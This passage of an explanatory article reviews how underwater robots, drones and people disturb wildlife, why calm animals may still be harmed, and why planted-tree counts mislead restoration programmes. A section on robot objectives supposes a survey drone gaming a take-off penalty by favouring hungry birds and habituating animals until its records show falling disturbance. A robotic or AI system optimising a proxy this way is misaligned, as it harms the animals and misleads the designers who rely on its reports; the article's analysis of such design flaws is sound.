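The differences were statistically significant at every reef. But fish in the same frame react to each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations would. The baseline may also hide part of the effect, since a fish that is wary of a vehicle 4 metres away is already disturbed.

Cai and colleagues describe the response with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends:

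f(x) = H + (C − H) ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here x is the distance to the robot and f(x) is the average distance of the fish from shelter. C is that average when the fish are undisturbed, and H is the average when they are hiding. The curve is halfway between C and H at x₀, and k sets how steep the curve is.

To read a flight initiation distance from the curve, the researcher chooses a fraction α of the undisturbed value and finds the robot distance at which f(x) falls to αC. Solving for x gives:

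x = x₀ − (1/k) × ln[ C(1 − α) ÷ (αC − H) ]

Suppose that undisturbed fish stay an average of 100 centimetres from the coral (C) and hiding fish 40 centimetres (H), with x₀ = 3 metres and k = 2 per metre. The flight initiation distance is then 4.2 metres if α is 0.95 and 3.3 metres if α is 0.8. A robot's distance limit would therefore depend partly on how large a change its designers chose to tolerate. The formula has no solution if H is greater than αC, so fish that shift only slightly would have no flight initiation distance even though the robot disturbed them.

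The team suggests that designers could use the curve to compare vehicles, aiming for smaller values of k and x₀. A smaller x₀ lets the robot come closer, but a smaller k is not always an improvement. In the example above, halving k makes the curve gentler and increases the flight initiation distance from 4.2 to 5.4 metres.

No one has yet fitted the curve to real distances. A single camera could not measure them accurately, so Cai and colleagues used the time before the vehicle passed overhead, which can stand in for distance only if the vehicle moves at a steady speed. At the reef with the strongest response, the fish began hiding about 13 seconds before a low pass and 16 seconds before a high one, but they moved a shorter distance during the high passes. The vehicle may have been visible sooner when it was higher. If this result holds, raising a vehicle's altitude would make the disturbance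 milder but longer.

### Thrusters, flippers and divers

A robot that looks like a harmless animal might disturb fish less. *Characterizing Wildlife Response to Biomimetic and Conventional Underwater Vehicles* tested this idea at another reef nearby by comparing 18 passes by CUREE, 17 by a robot shaped like a sea turtle and four by a diver. For each pass, the team calculated the change

Δ = middle − ½(start + end)

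where each term is the median of a measurement during that part of the pass. One of the measurements, *spatial entropy*, describes how evenly the fish are spread across the picture, and falls when they bunch together.

| Average change during a pass | Thruster vehicle | Turtle robot | Diver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fish in view | −3.1 | −2.6 | −9.8 |
| Spatial entropy | −0.46 | −0.19 | −0.85 |
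| Average height of fish in the picture | +38 pixels | no clear change | +157 pixels |
| Distance to shelter | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

Both robots disturbed the fish. The turtle robot had somewhat smaller effects on most measures, but the experiment does not establish that it disturbs fish less. The team compared the robots on six measures, and six independent tests at the usual 5% level have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive. The largest difference, in spatial entropy, had a p-value of 0.037 before correction for multiple tests and 0.22 afterwards. The turtle robot also made all its passes before CUREE began, and it struggled in the current.

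Roughly a third or more of the fish disappeared from view when the diver passed, compared with a fifth to just under a third for CUREE. The difference in raw counts is much larger because the diver swam on the previous day, when 25 to 30 fish were normally in view instead of 10 to 15. Four passes are too few to measure the gap well.

Distance to shelter, the measure Cai and colleagues had relied on, barely changed even though the fish were visibly fleeing. Many had swum up and away from the reef instead of into the coral. If one fish moves half a metre closer to shelter and another moves half a metre farther away, the average stays the same. Counting the fish in view worked better because the count falls whichever way they flee.

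But a fish count would have been a poor measure in the earlier experiment, because the fish moved closer to the coral while the number in view did not change significantly. A measure that works on one reef can fail on another, so a robot that monitors its own effect on animals needs several. The flight initiation times, which the team calculated with the same kind of curve, also support using more than one measure. Judged by fish count, the fish reacted 22 seconds before CUREE arrived and 11 seconds before the diver did. A designer who looked only at these times would conclude that the diver disturbed the fish less, even though the fish count fell much more for the diver. The software that counted the fish also missed many of the smallest ones, which often stay near the coral.

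### Penguins, pavements and farms

Evidence on other ground robots is sparse. In the best-known experiment, Le Maho and colleagues (*Rovers minimize human disturbance in research on wild animals*, 2014) compared how penguins reacted to a small remote-controlled rover and to people. The rover caused a weaker and shorter stress response, judged from both heart rate and behaviour. The birds calmed down soon after it stopped. Unlike people, the rover did not disrupt the colony's layout.

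Research on how animals react to delivery robots mostly concerns pets. *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of more than 200 dog owners, in which 61% of the dogs were neutral when they first met a delivery robot, 8% avoided it and 9% reacted aggressively. Many of the dogs that reacted badly did not get used to the robots. These are owners' reports about animals that live with people and machines, so they are a weak guide to how a fox or a deer would react.

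Tran and colleagues found 45 papers on animals and autonomous vehicles, drones and robots, but only nine directly studied the animals' interactions. They point out that the safety standard for personal care robots, EN ISO 13482, groups animals with other "safety-related objects", which in practice makes a dog equivalent to a fixed obstacle.

Their review left out technology for conservation and smart farming. Some experiments have taken place on fish farms, where captive fish such as salmon may behave differently from wild ones. On land, robots that weed or mow fields are hazardous mainly for the same reason as robotic lawnmowers, which is that their tools move near the ground with nobody watching. But fields contain different animals, such as young hares and ground-nesting birds, and the hedgehog tests can't be used to estimate how often a farm robot would hit them.

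## Does a calm animal mean an unharmed animal?

Most of the experiments on drones and underwater vehicles recorded what an observer or a camera could see, such as a raised head, a take-off or a fish darting into coral. Visible reaction is therefore also a proxy metric for what people usually want to know, which is whether the robot leaves the animal suffering, short of food, or less likely to survive and breed. It can mislead, because an animal can sit still while its body reacts strongly, or flee and suffer almost no harm.

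### Hidden stress

The best-known example of animals reacting without showing it comes from American black bears. Mark Ditmer of the University of Minnesota and his colleagues fitted four wild bears with heart monitors and GPS collars, and flew a small drone 20 metres above them 18 times. The bears reacted visibly to only two of the flights, but their heart rates rose even when they showed no reaction, according to The Wildlife Society's *Drones quicken the heart rates of bears*. In the most extreme case, a bear's heart rate rose from 41 to 162 beats a minute. This bear moved nearly 7 kilometres in the next 28 hours, into a neighbouring female's territory, according to Science News' *A UFO would stress out a bear*. The bears reacted more strongly in wind, which masked the sound of the approaching drone. Their heart rates returned to normal within about half an hour.

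A fast heartbeat is not an injury, and these results don't show that the bears ate less or raised fewer cubs. Heart rate is also a proxy, but it picks up reactions that a camera misses.

Research on seabirds and human visitors suggests that such hidden reactions can matter. Beale (2004), in *The effects of human disturbance on breeding and foraging birds*, studied kittiwakes and guillemots on the cliffs of St Abb's Head in Scotland. Both species seem to tolerate people, yet measures of human disturbance explained more of the variation in their nesting success than any other factor. Beale thought changes in behaviour were unlikely to have caused the kittiwakes' nests to fail, and that effects linked to heart rate were a plausible cause, though the evidence for this is indirect.

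Beale treated visitors as if the birds saw them as predators. In this model, the risk a bird perceives from N people at a distance D is:

risk = 1 − (1 − 1/D)ᴺ, which is roughly N/D

Ten people at 100 metres therefore count about as much as one person at 10 metres, so a fixed distance limit protects birds less as the group grows. If birds see drones in the same way, a limit tested with one drone would be too short for a fleet, as the small zebra experiment in Kenya also suggested.

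### Animals that really do seem calm

Some animals show no hidden reaction either. Geldart, Barnas and colleagues (2022), in *A colonial-nesting seabird shows no heart-rate response to drone-based population surveys*, measured the heart rates of 11 common eiders, a sea duck, on an island in Arctic Canada, using devices placed in the nests so that they did not have to handle the birds. A drone surveyed the colony from 30 metres up, in two flights lasting 43 minutes in total. None of the 11 eiders left her nest, and heart rates did not differ significantly between the control period and the flights, whether the drone was within 150 metres or more than 300 metres away (p = 0.82).

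This is good evidence against a reaction like the bears', but weaker evidence against a small one, because it rests on 93 ten-second samples. The eiders may also have become used to drones from earlier flights that season. They were on average about a week into incubation, and the team did not test the last stage, when a fasting female has used up most of her fat. Geldart and colleagues warn against applying the result to other species. In the only earlier study they knew of on drones and birds' heart rates, king penguins' heart rates rose when a drone flew 2 to 50 metres above the ground.

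Colombelli-Négrel, Sach and colleagues (2023) measured the heart rates of captive koalas with a Fitbit and found a limited behavioural response to drones and no physiological one (*Koalas showed limited behavioural response and no physiological response to drones*). At Ningaloo Reef in Western Australia, Reynolds, Redcliffe and colleagues clipped motion sensors to the fins of whale sharks and flew a drone 10 to 60 metres above them (*Using biotelemetry to assess drone effects on whale sharks*). They found no evidence that the sharks dived more or swam harder. The sensors record movement in more detail than an observer can, but a shark whose heart rate rose while its tail beat stayed the same would still appear undisturbed.

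An observer therefore cannot tell whether a still animal resembles the bears or the eiders. Velilla and colleagues acknowledge that their Wadden Sea results may underestimate disturbance for this reason, and they want future studies to include physiological measurements.

### What fades with habituation

Ditmer, Werden and colleagues (2019) implanted heart monitors in five captive black bears to test whether bears get used to drones (*Bears habituate to the repeated exposure of a novel stimulus*). A drone flew 15 metres above the bears' enclosure five times a day, two days a week, for four weeks in spring. For each flight, the team compared each bear's highest heart rate with the upper end of its normal range during the half hour before that day's first flight. They considered the bears habituated once the average increase stayed at or below 10 beats a minute.

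The bears as a group reached that point in the third week, although most individual bears did not fall below 10 beats until the fourth. The flights then stopped for 118 days. When they resumed in autumn, the bears reacted about as little as they had at the end of spring.

The response that faded was a brief rise in heart rate. Ditmer and colleagues did not measure longer-term effects, and they warn that frequent flights may have some. Measuring stress hormones could help detect these effects, but Ditmer told Mongabay (*Study finds bears react then habituate to drones*, 2019) that it would be hard to link such measurements to particular flights, because wild bears have many other sources of stress. Habituation could also put bears at risk on roads, because a bear that has learned to ignore mechanical sounds may be less careful when it hears traffic. The bears in the study already lived with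 people and lawnmowers, so wild bears would probably take longer to habituate.

In elephants, visible signs of disturbance can fade faster than other changes in behaviour. Carey-Douglas, Jasperse-Sjolander and colleagues (2025), in *Elephant habituation to drones as a behavioural observation tool*, flew a drone 120 metres above 14 groups in northern Kenya, up to four times each. On first flights, an average of 9.5% of the elephants in a group showed disturbed behaviour, such as raising the trunk or bunching together. On repeat flights, 3.2% did. But the elephants' odds of feeding were also 28% lower when the drone arrived overhead than in the minutes before the flight, and 50% lower just after it had landed.

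The team concludes that some of these changes persisted in repeat flights. But their statistical model estimates a single feeding effect for first and repeat flights together, so it can't show whether that effect also shrank with experience. Elephants were also much more likely to rest after the drone had landed. A resting elephant looks the same as one standing still to listen for the drone's return, so this could be a sign of either calm or continued alertness.

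### Why the worst-placed animals may stay

Gill, Norris and Sutherland (2001), in *Why behavioural responses may not reflect the population consequences of human disturbance*, argue that ranking animals by how strongly they react can give the wrong order of harm, even when their reactions are observed perfectly. They wrote about people disturbing wildlife, but the argument applies equally to robots.

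They start from the premise that disturbance matters for conservation only if it lowers survival or reproduction enough to make a population decline. Someone who cares about the welfare of individual animals would reject this premise, since fear can be bad for a bear even if bears don't become rarer. An animal's decision to leave, however, depends not only on the harm it would suffer by staying but also on the quality of its present site, the distance to the next one, the number of competitors and predators there, and what it has invested in its current place, such as a territory. An animal may therefore leave because of a minor nuisance if there is good habitat nearby, but has to put up with a serious one if it has nowhere to go.

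Combining the two factors gives four cases:

| | Staying would cost little | Staying would cost a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Good habitat nearby** | Many leave and lose little | Many leave and avoid most of the cost |
| **No good habitat nearby** | Most stay and lose little | Most stay, and fewer survive or breed |

An observer who counts departures would prioritize the animals in the top row, but the animals in most danger are at the bottom right, and they behave just like the safe ones at the bottom left. Gill and colleagues apply the same reasoning to other reactions, such as increased vigilance, reduced feeding and neglect of the young. These can reduce survival or breeding, but researchers have to measure by how much before using them to estimate harm to a population.

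The same argument implies that visible reactions can exaggerate harm. Wigeon, a type of duck, readily fly from people, but they can often easily find the short grass they graze on elsewhere. *Disturbance does not have a significant impact on waders in an estuary*, by Goss-Custard, Hoppe and colleagues, looked at an estuary close to built-up areas and concluded that it mattered how much birds and people overlapped in time and space. A robot that never flew near a nervous but secure flock might give up useful data for little benefit to the birds.

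Counting departures is still the right method for some purposes. If a reserve manager wants birds to use a particular lagoon, a robot that drives them away has failed, even if they do well elsewhere.

### Well-fed birds fly first

Gill and colleagues offered a theoretical argument with little direct evidence. Beale and Monaghan (2004), in *Behavioural responses to human disturbance*, tested the argument on turnstones, small shorebirds that feed on rocky coasts in winter. They worked at two sites 6 kilometres apart in south-east Scotland. At low tide on three consecutive days, they scattered about 450 grams of mealworms among the birds at one site. At the other site they approached the birds in the same way but left no food. On the fourth day they put out no food at either site, and an observer walked along the shore towards each flock. They later swapped the sites' roles, and completed six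 such trials.

In all six trials, the fed flock took off at a greater distance from the observer than the hungrier flock did (p = 0.038). If a strong reaction indicated vulnerability, the hungrier birds should have fled first. Fed birds also interrupted their feeding more often to look for predators (p = 0.011). They flew farther in five of the six trials, though the effect on flight length differed between the sites.

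Beale estimated that the mealworms gave each bird about 65 kilojoules a day, or 22% of the most a wintering turnstone is thought to need. That is a large supplement, and each site usefully served as its own comparison. But the experiment covered only two sites, and the team measured take-off distance only once per flock in each trial. The food improved the birds' condition and also made the site richer, so it is unclear which change made them readier to leave. The experiment supports Gill and colleagues on how birds decide when to flee, but the team did not measure survival, and the results do not show that the unfed birds came to harm.

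Oystercatchers follow a similar pattern without anyone feeding them. As winter progresses, they need more energy while their feeding conditions get worse, so they have less spare time to make up for an interruption. Stillman and Goss-Custard (2002), in *Seasonal changes in the response of oystercatchers Haematopus ostralegus to human disturbance*, found that later in winter the birds came closer to a source of disturbance and returned sooner afterwards. Flight initiation distances could therefore make the birds seem more vulnerable in October than in February, although they were less vulnerable in October. Stillman and Goss-Custard recommend measuring how easily animals are meeting their needs as well as how they react. They would give priority to species that must feed for most of the day and still react strongly.

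### From one flight to a population

To find out whether a disturbance does lasting harm, researchers have to trace its effects through several steps. The *Population Consequences of Disturbance* framework sets these out. Working groups in the United States developed it for whales, seals and other marine mammals, and Pirotta, Booth and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the population consequences of disturbance*, argue that it suits land animals too. Its chain is:

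exposure → behaviour and physiology → health → vital rates → population

*Exposure* covers how many animals encounter the disturbance, how often and for how long. Activity in one place may expose a few resident animals many times, or many wandering animals once each (Keen, Beltran and colleagues, 2021, *Emerging themes in Population Consequences of Disturbance models*). A robot that surveys the same reef every week would repeatedly expose the fish that live there.

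*Behaviour and physiology* are the immediate responses, such as a missed meal or a faster heartbeat. Nearly all the robot studies described so far measure only these responses. Even the marine mammal models mostly leave out physiology, because it is hard to measure in wild animals.

*Health* means the animal's internal condition, including its stress levels, immune system and energy stores. Most models represent health by energy stores alone. Some disturbances affect survival directly rather than through health, as when a mower cuts a hedgehog or a frightened parent leaves a chick exposed to a predator.

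*Vital rates* are the rates of survival, growth and reproduction. Researchers have data linking health to vital rates for only a few species. In elephant seals, one of these species, a mother's energy stores when she starts to nurse help to predict her pup's weight at weaning, which affects the pup's chance of survival. Keen and colleagues report that in the models, species that feed while nursing are most sensitive to lost feeding then, whereas those that nurse from stored fat are most sensitive during pregnancy.

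The *population* step combines these effects across all the animals, exposed or not. Suppose a robot disturbs 10% of the nests in a colony, and breeding success at those nests falls from 0.5 to 0.4 chicks per nest. The colony's average would fall only from 0.5 to 0.49. Pirotta and colleagues say the effects real models predicted were generally too small to show up in ordinary population counts in the short term, but could still matter over a longer period.

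As of the 2018 review, no model had used field data for every value. Modellers filled the gaps with values from related species, assumptions or expert estimates. The framework is therefore more useful for showing which measurements are missing than for calculating how many drone flights a colony can tolerate.

### The same flight on two energy budgets

A simple energy budget shows why an animal's circumstances matter so much. Except for the turnstone's daily need of 290 kilojoules, which comes from Beale's thesis, the numbers here are invented. If E is the energy a bird needs each day, c the energy it spends escaping, r the energy it gains per hour of feeding, T the hours available for feeding and t the hours it loses, its shortfall for the day is:

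shortfall = E + c − r(T − t), or zero if the result is negative

Suppose the tide exposes the rocks for 10 hours a day. One turnstone feeds on a rich shore and gains 50 kilojoules an hour, so it can meet its needs in under 6 hours. Another feeds on a poor shore, gains 29 kilojoules an hour and needs all 10 hours. A drone then makes each bird take off, so each burns 5 kilojoules and loses half an hour of feeding.

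- **Well-fed bird:** it could still gain 50 × 9.5 = 475 kilojoules and needs 295, so its shortfall is zero.
- **Hungry bird:** it can gain 29 × 9.5 = 275.5 kilojoules and needs 295, so its shortfall is 19.5.

If the hungry bird had 200 kilojoules of fat to spare, one such flight a day would use it up in a little over ten days. The well-fed bird could make the same flights all winter without running short of fat.

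If the hungry bird stays and only stops feeding for five minutes to watch the drone, its shortfall drops to about 2.4 kilojoules. Staying is therefore the sensible choice, but the bird still loses energy it cannot replace that day, whereas the well-fed bird that flew away can make up its loss. With eight such pauses in a day, the hungry bird would lose about as much energy as it would by taking off once. Small interruptions may add up similarly outside this example. In *Predicting the impacts of disturbance on shorebird mortality using a behaviour-based model*, West, Goss-Custard and colleagues (2002) modelled oystercatchers wintering on the Exe estuary in England and predicted that many small disturbances would do more damage than fewer large ones covering the same total area.

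### What a robot would learn from calm animals

These findings suggest a specific way for a robot's objective to go wrong. This is an inference, since none of the studies above trained a robot on animals' reactions. Suppose a survey drone's score is:

score = useful pictures − w × birds that take off

Here w is the weight of the penalty for each take-off. The drone can photograph either of two flocks equally well, one well fed and one hungry. The well-fed flock takes off and the hungry flock stays, so for any positive w, the drone scores better over the hungry birds. Raising w as a precaution would widen the difference in scores. A hard constraint based on reactions has a similar weakness. If the drone must leave when more than 10% of a flock takes off, a flock that is too hungry to fly will never make it leave.

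The drone could learn this without any information about hunger, simply by finding where and in which months it loses the fewest points. It could come to favour birds in late winter, animals with no other habitat nearby, and parents reluctant to leave their eggs. It could also improve its score by returning to the same animals until they stopped reacting. Its records would then show disturbance falling from month to month, whether or not the animals were feeding and breeding as well as before.

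Using another visible sign instead of take-offs would not solve the problem. Software that raises an alarm when animals become vigilant would react earlier, but the elephants that seemed to be resting might not have triggered it. Another visible sign, distance to shelter, has already failed as a measure at one Caribbean reef.

A designer can still use visible reactions to decide when the robot should withdraw. A mass take-off is a good reason to do so, because at best the birds have wasted some energy. But the robot should not come closer or stay longer just because the birds haven't taken off. Limits on distance and duration have to be based on information that the animals' behaviour at that moment does not provide, such as the season, the food supply, the stage of breeding and the number of visits the same animals have already had.

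## Why did counting planted trees fail, and what measures work better?

A restoration robot's objective needs to include a measure of restoration as well as of the robot's effect on animals. The usual measure of restoration has been the number of trees planted. Governments paid people to plant trees long before drones began scattering seed, so their programmes show the results of using this measure.

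A count of planted trees can be enormous and accurate even if most of the trees have died, if the survivors have added no forest, or if few animals can live among them. PCIJ's *National Greenwashing Program* (2025), a Philippine journalistic investigation, describes a brochure in which the government credits its National Greening Program with 1.8 billion seedlings on two million hectares. The former environment official who designed the programme's manual had hoped for thriving native forests, but he admits that this is not happening. Mexico's government credits its Sembrando Vida ("sowing life") programme with 1.1 billion trees on more than a million hectares in six years, according to Ceccam's *Sembrando Vida, recuento necesario* (2026).

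### How many of the trees live

*The road to recovery* (Banin, Raine and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 176 sites in tropical and subtropical Asia where people had planted trees to restore forest. Most projects in the region plant nursery saplings, and the average height at planting was 42 centimetres.

| Time since planting | Sites | Average share of trees dead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
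| 1 year | 93 | 18% | 15–22% |
| 2 years | 66 | 26% | 20–33% |
| 3 years | 33 | 33% | 21–50% |
| 4 years | 20 | 29% | 23–36% |
| 5–10 years | 26 | 44% | 40–49% |
| More than 10 years | 14 | 48% | 37–61% |

Each row covers a different set of sites, which is why the average can fall between the third and fourth years.

Mortality varied widely around these averages. On open, degraded land, 25% of the saplings died in the first year, compared with 9% in degraded forest, where older trees give shade. After five to ten years, the losses were 54% and 31%. In the first three years, the site where a tree stood explained between a quarter and a half of the variation in mortality, while its species explained less than 7%. Climate explained little. Banin and colleagues conclude that something local affects whole sites at once, possibly the environment, the planting methods or the people involved.

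Ordinary plantings may do worse than these, since people who count surviving trees are probably also looking after them. In the Philippines' National Greening Program, 61% of sampled seedlings were alive in 2012, the programme's second year, according to PIDS's *PHL greening program falls below government's target*. The Commission on Audit's *National Greening Program* (2019) lists sites where nothing survived, including a 40-hectare site that was too steep or otherwise unsuitable and a 60-hectare site planted with the wrong species for the place. In its first year, the programme had no budget for surveying land before planting it.

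### Living trees without more forest

Surviving trees don't necessarily increase the area of forest. Coleman, Schultz and colleagues (2021), in *Limited effects of tree planting on forest canopy cover and rural livelihoods*, studied 430 government plantations in the Kangra district of Himachal Pradesh, in northern India. The oldest dated from 1965. The team mapped the plantations with local people, then used satellite images from six years between 1991 and 2018 to estimate how much of each one had tree canopy over more than 40% of the ground. They analysed the results with this model:

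cover = α + P(τ) + θ + ε

Here τ is the number of years since planting (negative before it), and P(τ) is the effect of planting at that age. α is a constant, θ is the effect of anything that happened across the same village council area that year, and ε is the remaining variation. Without θ, greening caused by a run of wet years across the whole area could be mistaken for an effect of planting.

If planting had worked, P would rise with τ, but it stayed close to zero. Even plantations more than 20 years old had no meaningful gain in canopy over new ones. The kind of forest changed slightly for the worse. Twenty-year-old plantations had about 10% less cover of broadleaf trees, which local people value for firewood and fodder. (A more flexible version of the model also showed a decline in broadleaf cover, but it was mostly not statistically significant.)

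Coleman and colleagues looked for but did not find evidence for one possible defence of the programme, that planting stopped the forest from shrinking. If it had, canopy would have been falling before planting and falling more slowly afterwards.

Their measure could still have missed some growth because it registers a change only when a patch crosses the 40% threshold. A patch that thickened from 10% to 35%, or from 45% to 80%, would appear unchanged. The second case may matter here, because most planting took place where some trees already stood. The study also covers only one district, although the team chose it partly because its strong local institutions made success more likely than elsewhere in India.

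National figures from the Philippines show a similar gap. The programme set out in 2011 to regain 1.5 million hectares of forest in six years. Forest cover grew by 177,441 hectares between 2010 and 2015, about 12% of the target. The auditors attribute more than half of that gain to existing forest growing back naturally, helped by a ban on felling. They think new plantations could account for the growth in open forest, about 90,000 hectares or 6% of the target.

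These figures are somewhat unfair to the programme. Mapping took place from 2013 to 2016, too early to show many of the later plantings. About 28% of the planned area was also meant for crops such as coffee, cacao and fruit, which the national mapping agency does not class as forest. Even if the programme had met its planting target on that land and every plant had survived, it would have added nothing to the forest statistics.

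### More forest without its former life

To find out how close a planted forest has come to a natural one, Banin and colleagues compared restored plots with old-growth forest nearby:

recovery = ln(value in restored forest ÷ value in old-growth forest)

About 19 years after the land was last disturbed, planted plots scored −1.36 for the carbon stored above ground, on a scale where zero means equal to old growth. This means they held about 26% as much carbon as old growth. Their *basal area*, the combined cross-section of the tree trunks, was 54% of old growth's. They had an estimated 52% as many tree species, at an average of 24 years, but the confidence interval runs from 25% to 108%, so the true gap could be large or non-existent.

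The team also compared planted plots with neighbouring land left to regrow. Basal area increased about twice as fast on the planted plots, but the number of tree species did not differ clearly. The growth result comes from only three studies, whose plots researchers were following closely. This may explain why it seems to contradict the lack of any gain in Himachal Pradesh, where Coleman and colleagues examined ordinary government plantations in randomly chosen villages. Planting can speed up recovery, but an average programme may not achieve this.

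Neither team counted animals. The Philippine auditors cite research linking plantations of introduced trees with poorer wildlife habitat and lost biodiversity, and only about 14% of the area planted between 2011 and 2016 had native trees. They also cite a study that found improvements in soil and wildlife at the programme's sites compared with land outside it. Both findings can be true, because a plantation may support more animals than a burnt hillside but fewer than a native forest.

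Planting does the most damage where there was never a forest. Larks and other birds that nest on open ground lose their habitat when trees close over natural grassland. The World Economic Forum's *What can we learn from India's 200 years of tree planting?* (2023) warns that places where trees are naturally scarce need reviving too. But official definitions can count such places as degraded forest. The Philippine auditors describe an area that the national map classes as grassland, conclude that it is "therefore" degraded forest land, and say the programme should have considered it for planting. Much tropical grassland is former forest, but a rule that treats all grassland this way would also send a planting team or a seeding drone to natural grassland.

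### Three faults in the count

**Counting planted trees leaves out what happens after planting day.** In Ilocos Norte, in the northern Philippines, the government let a solar company cut about 8,129 trees, most of them planted under an earlier reforestation project. In return, the company has to plant 100 seedlings for every tree it cuts. The count of planted trees would rise by more than 800,000, with nothing subtracted for the cut trees, even though those trees had already survived for decades and nobody knows how many of the seedlings will.

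**Counting planted trees rewards easy sites and hardy species.** The Philippine programme was supposed to give priority to 143 watersheds that supply irrigation systems. Almost ten years later it had not covered them all, because officials had begun where communities were easiest to mobilise. Coleman and colleagues point to foresters in Himachal Pradesh whose superiors judge them by planting targets. These foresters have a reason to choose trees that can survive neglect, even if local people have little use for them. This could explain part of the shift away from broadleaf trees.

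**A count of planted trees leaves out whatever lived there before.** It goes up even when a farmer clears jungle to plant saplings. The clearest example is Mexico's programme, which began in 2019 and pays farmers 5,000 pesos a month to grow timber trees and crops on small plots. Only land without forest qualified, which gave people a strong reason to clear forest first, as Mexico News Daily's *Is the massive government tree-planting program doing more harm than good?* explains. Some participants said programme staff had told them to do so.

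Several sources indicate that this happened on a large scale. The newspaper El Universal checked 5,142 plots in the state of Quintana Roo against satellite pictures and found clearing on at least 1,032 of them, covering more than 2,500 hectares, Mexico News Daily reports. A professor quoted by UNAM (2022), Mexico's national university, attributes the loss of about 72,830 hectares of forest to the programme. In EcoAméricas' *Impacts of Mexican agroforestry drive scrutinized*, an analyst points out that the areas with the most participants also had the worst deforestation.

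That overlap does not prove that the programme caused the clearing, since poor rural areas might have had both anyway. The strongest evidence comes from Perez Ponciano and Rojas (2025), who in *Sembrando Vida* used satellite images and statistical methods designed to separate the programme's effect from other causes. They estimate that the programme reduced forest cover in Chiapas, Mexico's southernmost state, by an average of 1,166 to 1,524 hectares per municipality.

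CONEVAL's official evaluation, *Evaluación de Impacto cualitativa del Programa Sembrando Vida* (2024), draws on nine case studies and reports better access to food, higher incomes for most participants, and stronger community ties. The evaluators left possible effects on environmental recovery, one of the programme's stated aims, to a later analysis because participants had spent only about three years in the programme on average.

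### From seeds dropped to trees alive

A seeding drone can repeat all three faults if it is rewarded for dropping seed, as the drones in Jiao and colleagues' grassland fleet are. Dropping seeds instead of planting saplings also adds two stages at which most of the plants may be lost. The following example starts with 100,000 seeds dropped on open land. The first two rates are invented, and the last is the five-to-ten-year survival rate that Banin and colleagues found on open land.

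| Stage | Share that gets through | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds dropped | – | 100,000 |
| Seeds that germinate | 20% | 20,000 |
| Seedlings that reach the size of a nursery sapling | 10% | 2,000 |
| Trees alive 5–10 years later | 46% | 920 |

An operator who advertised 100,000 trees would overstate the result more than a hundredfold. A team that planted 100,000 nursery saplings on the same land could expect about 46,000 living trees, 50 times as many as the operator, but both projects would report the same number planted.

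The drone might still be the better choice, since what matters for the budget is the cost of each living tree:

cost per living tree = cost per seed or sapling ÷ share that survives

In this example, drones would be cheaper if dropping a seed cost less than a fiftieth as much as raising and planting a sapling. They would also need far more seed, which can be a problem where native seed is scarce. But the comparison depends heavily on survival in the early stages. If only 2% of the seedlings reached sapling size instead of 10%, 184 trees would remain at the end, and the drone's cost per living tree would be five times as high. An operator therefore has to measure these rates in marked plots on the same kind of land, since a flight log contains only the first number in the table.

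Some of the trees counted after drone seeding would have grown anyway. If a site has 920 new trees and 600 would have come up without the drone, the drone added only 320. A seeding project therefore needs similar unseeded ground for comparison.

Designers can't simply reward the drone for living trees instead of dropped seeds, because it may fly thousands of missions before anyone knows how the first one turned out. They would have to reward it for predicted survival, and survival is hard to predict from a map. In Banin and colleagues' models, factors such as elevation, rainfall, habitat and wood density together explained only 2% to 24% of the variation in mortality. A drone trained on a weak prediction tends to seed the places where that prediction is too optimistic. Seeding a small trial area first and waiting a year or two before seeding the rest would be slower, but it would give designers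 local results to work from.

### What each replacement would reward

**Survival rate.** To be paid, community groups in the Philippine programme had to show that at least 85% of their seedlings were alive, and after three years the environment department certified the site. But the contracts also required the groups to replace dead seedlings from a reserve. If a group planted 1,000 seedlings, lost 400 and added 250 new ones, it would pass with 850 alive, although only 60% of the original seedlings had survived. Some of the 850 might have been planted only a few weeks earlier.

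Replanting is good practice, but it makes the survival rate a poor guide to how many trees will last. Auditors found that by 2018, average survival had fallen to 52% at 940 certified sites where the community groups had no long-term rights to the land. It was already 37% at the sites planted in 2015, whose third year would have ended only around the end of 2017. Either many trees died soon after the payments stopped, or some of the certificates were wrong. Both are plausible, since nobody was paid to keep weeding and some field officers admitted to estimating areas instead of walking round them. These sites do not represent the whole programme.

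A survival target also pushes planters towards hardy species and sheltered ground. In the Asian data, 69% of trees planted in degraded forest were alive after five to ten years, compared with 46% on open land. A robot rewarded equally for each living tree would therefore favour planting on land that already has trees. To remove this bias, the designer would have to reward a living tree on open land 1.5 times as much as one in degraded forest (0.69 ÷ 0.46). Rewarding growth instead would bias the robot against species with dense wood, which grew more slowly in degraded forest.

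Satellites can measure canopy cover over large areas, and old images show what was there before planting, which makes it harder to take credit for existing trees. But a timber crop can look like a recovering forest. The Philippine auditors show pictures of a site that regained its tree cover in four years. The trees there are Falcata, a fast-growing species that communities elsewhere in the programme tend because they expect to sell the timber. Anyone paid for canopy cover has a reason to choose fast-growing timber trees. On natural grassland, canopy cover is worse than useless as a measure because it rises as the habitat disappears.

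**Species counts.** A count of species gives some credit for variety, but it ignores which species they are. Suppose a grassland has 20 bird species. After planting, eight that need open ground disappear and 12 common woodland species arrive. The count rises from 20 to 24. A measure of overlap gives a very different impression:

overlap = species present both before and after ÷ all species present at either time = 12 ÷ 32 = 37.5%

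Planters can raise a count of tree species by adding a few individuals of many kinds, including introduced ones. Surveyors can raise a count of animals by searching for longer or over a larger area, so counts are comparable only if the effort was the same. Hiring experts to identify the species also costs money. Measuring how much the species on a site overlap with those found there before work began avoids some of these problems, but only if somebody surveyed the site at that time. On badly damaged land, the right comparison is with a healthy site instead.

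**Sound.** Recorders left in a forest can pick up birds, frogs and insects for weeks, and software can reduce the recordings to a single number. One type of index measures how evenly sound energy is spread across bands of frequency. If p is the share of the energy in each of n bands, the index is:

H = −Σ p ln p ÷ ln n

The spectral entropy of a recording runs from 0, when all the sound energy is in one frequency band, to 1, when every band has the same share. With ten bands, a bird whose song fills two of them equally scores ln 2 ÷ ln 10, or 0.30. Steady rain that fills all ten equally scores 1. An operator could raise the score by putting the recorder beside a noisy stream, and a recorder mounted on a drone would partly measure the noise of the rotors. Software that identifies individual species avoids giving noise a high score, but it must first be trained on the local calls. Neither method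 detects silent animals.

Comparing a planted site with unplanted land nearby shows what the planting added, while comparing it with an intact ecosystem shows how far it is from full recovery. A project may do well on one comparison and badly on the other. The planted plots in Asia, for example, gained trunk area twice as fast as nearby unplanted plots but still had only about half as much as old-growth forest.

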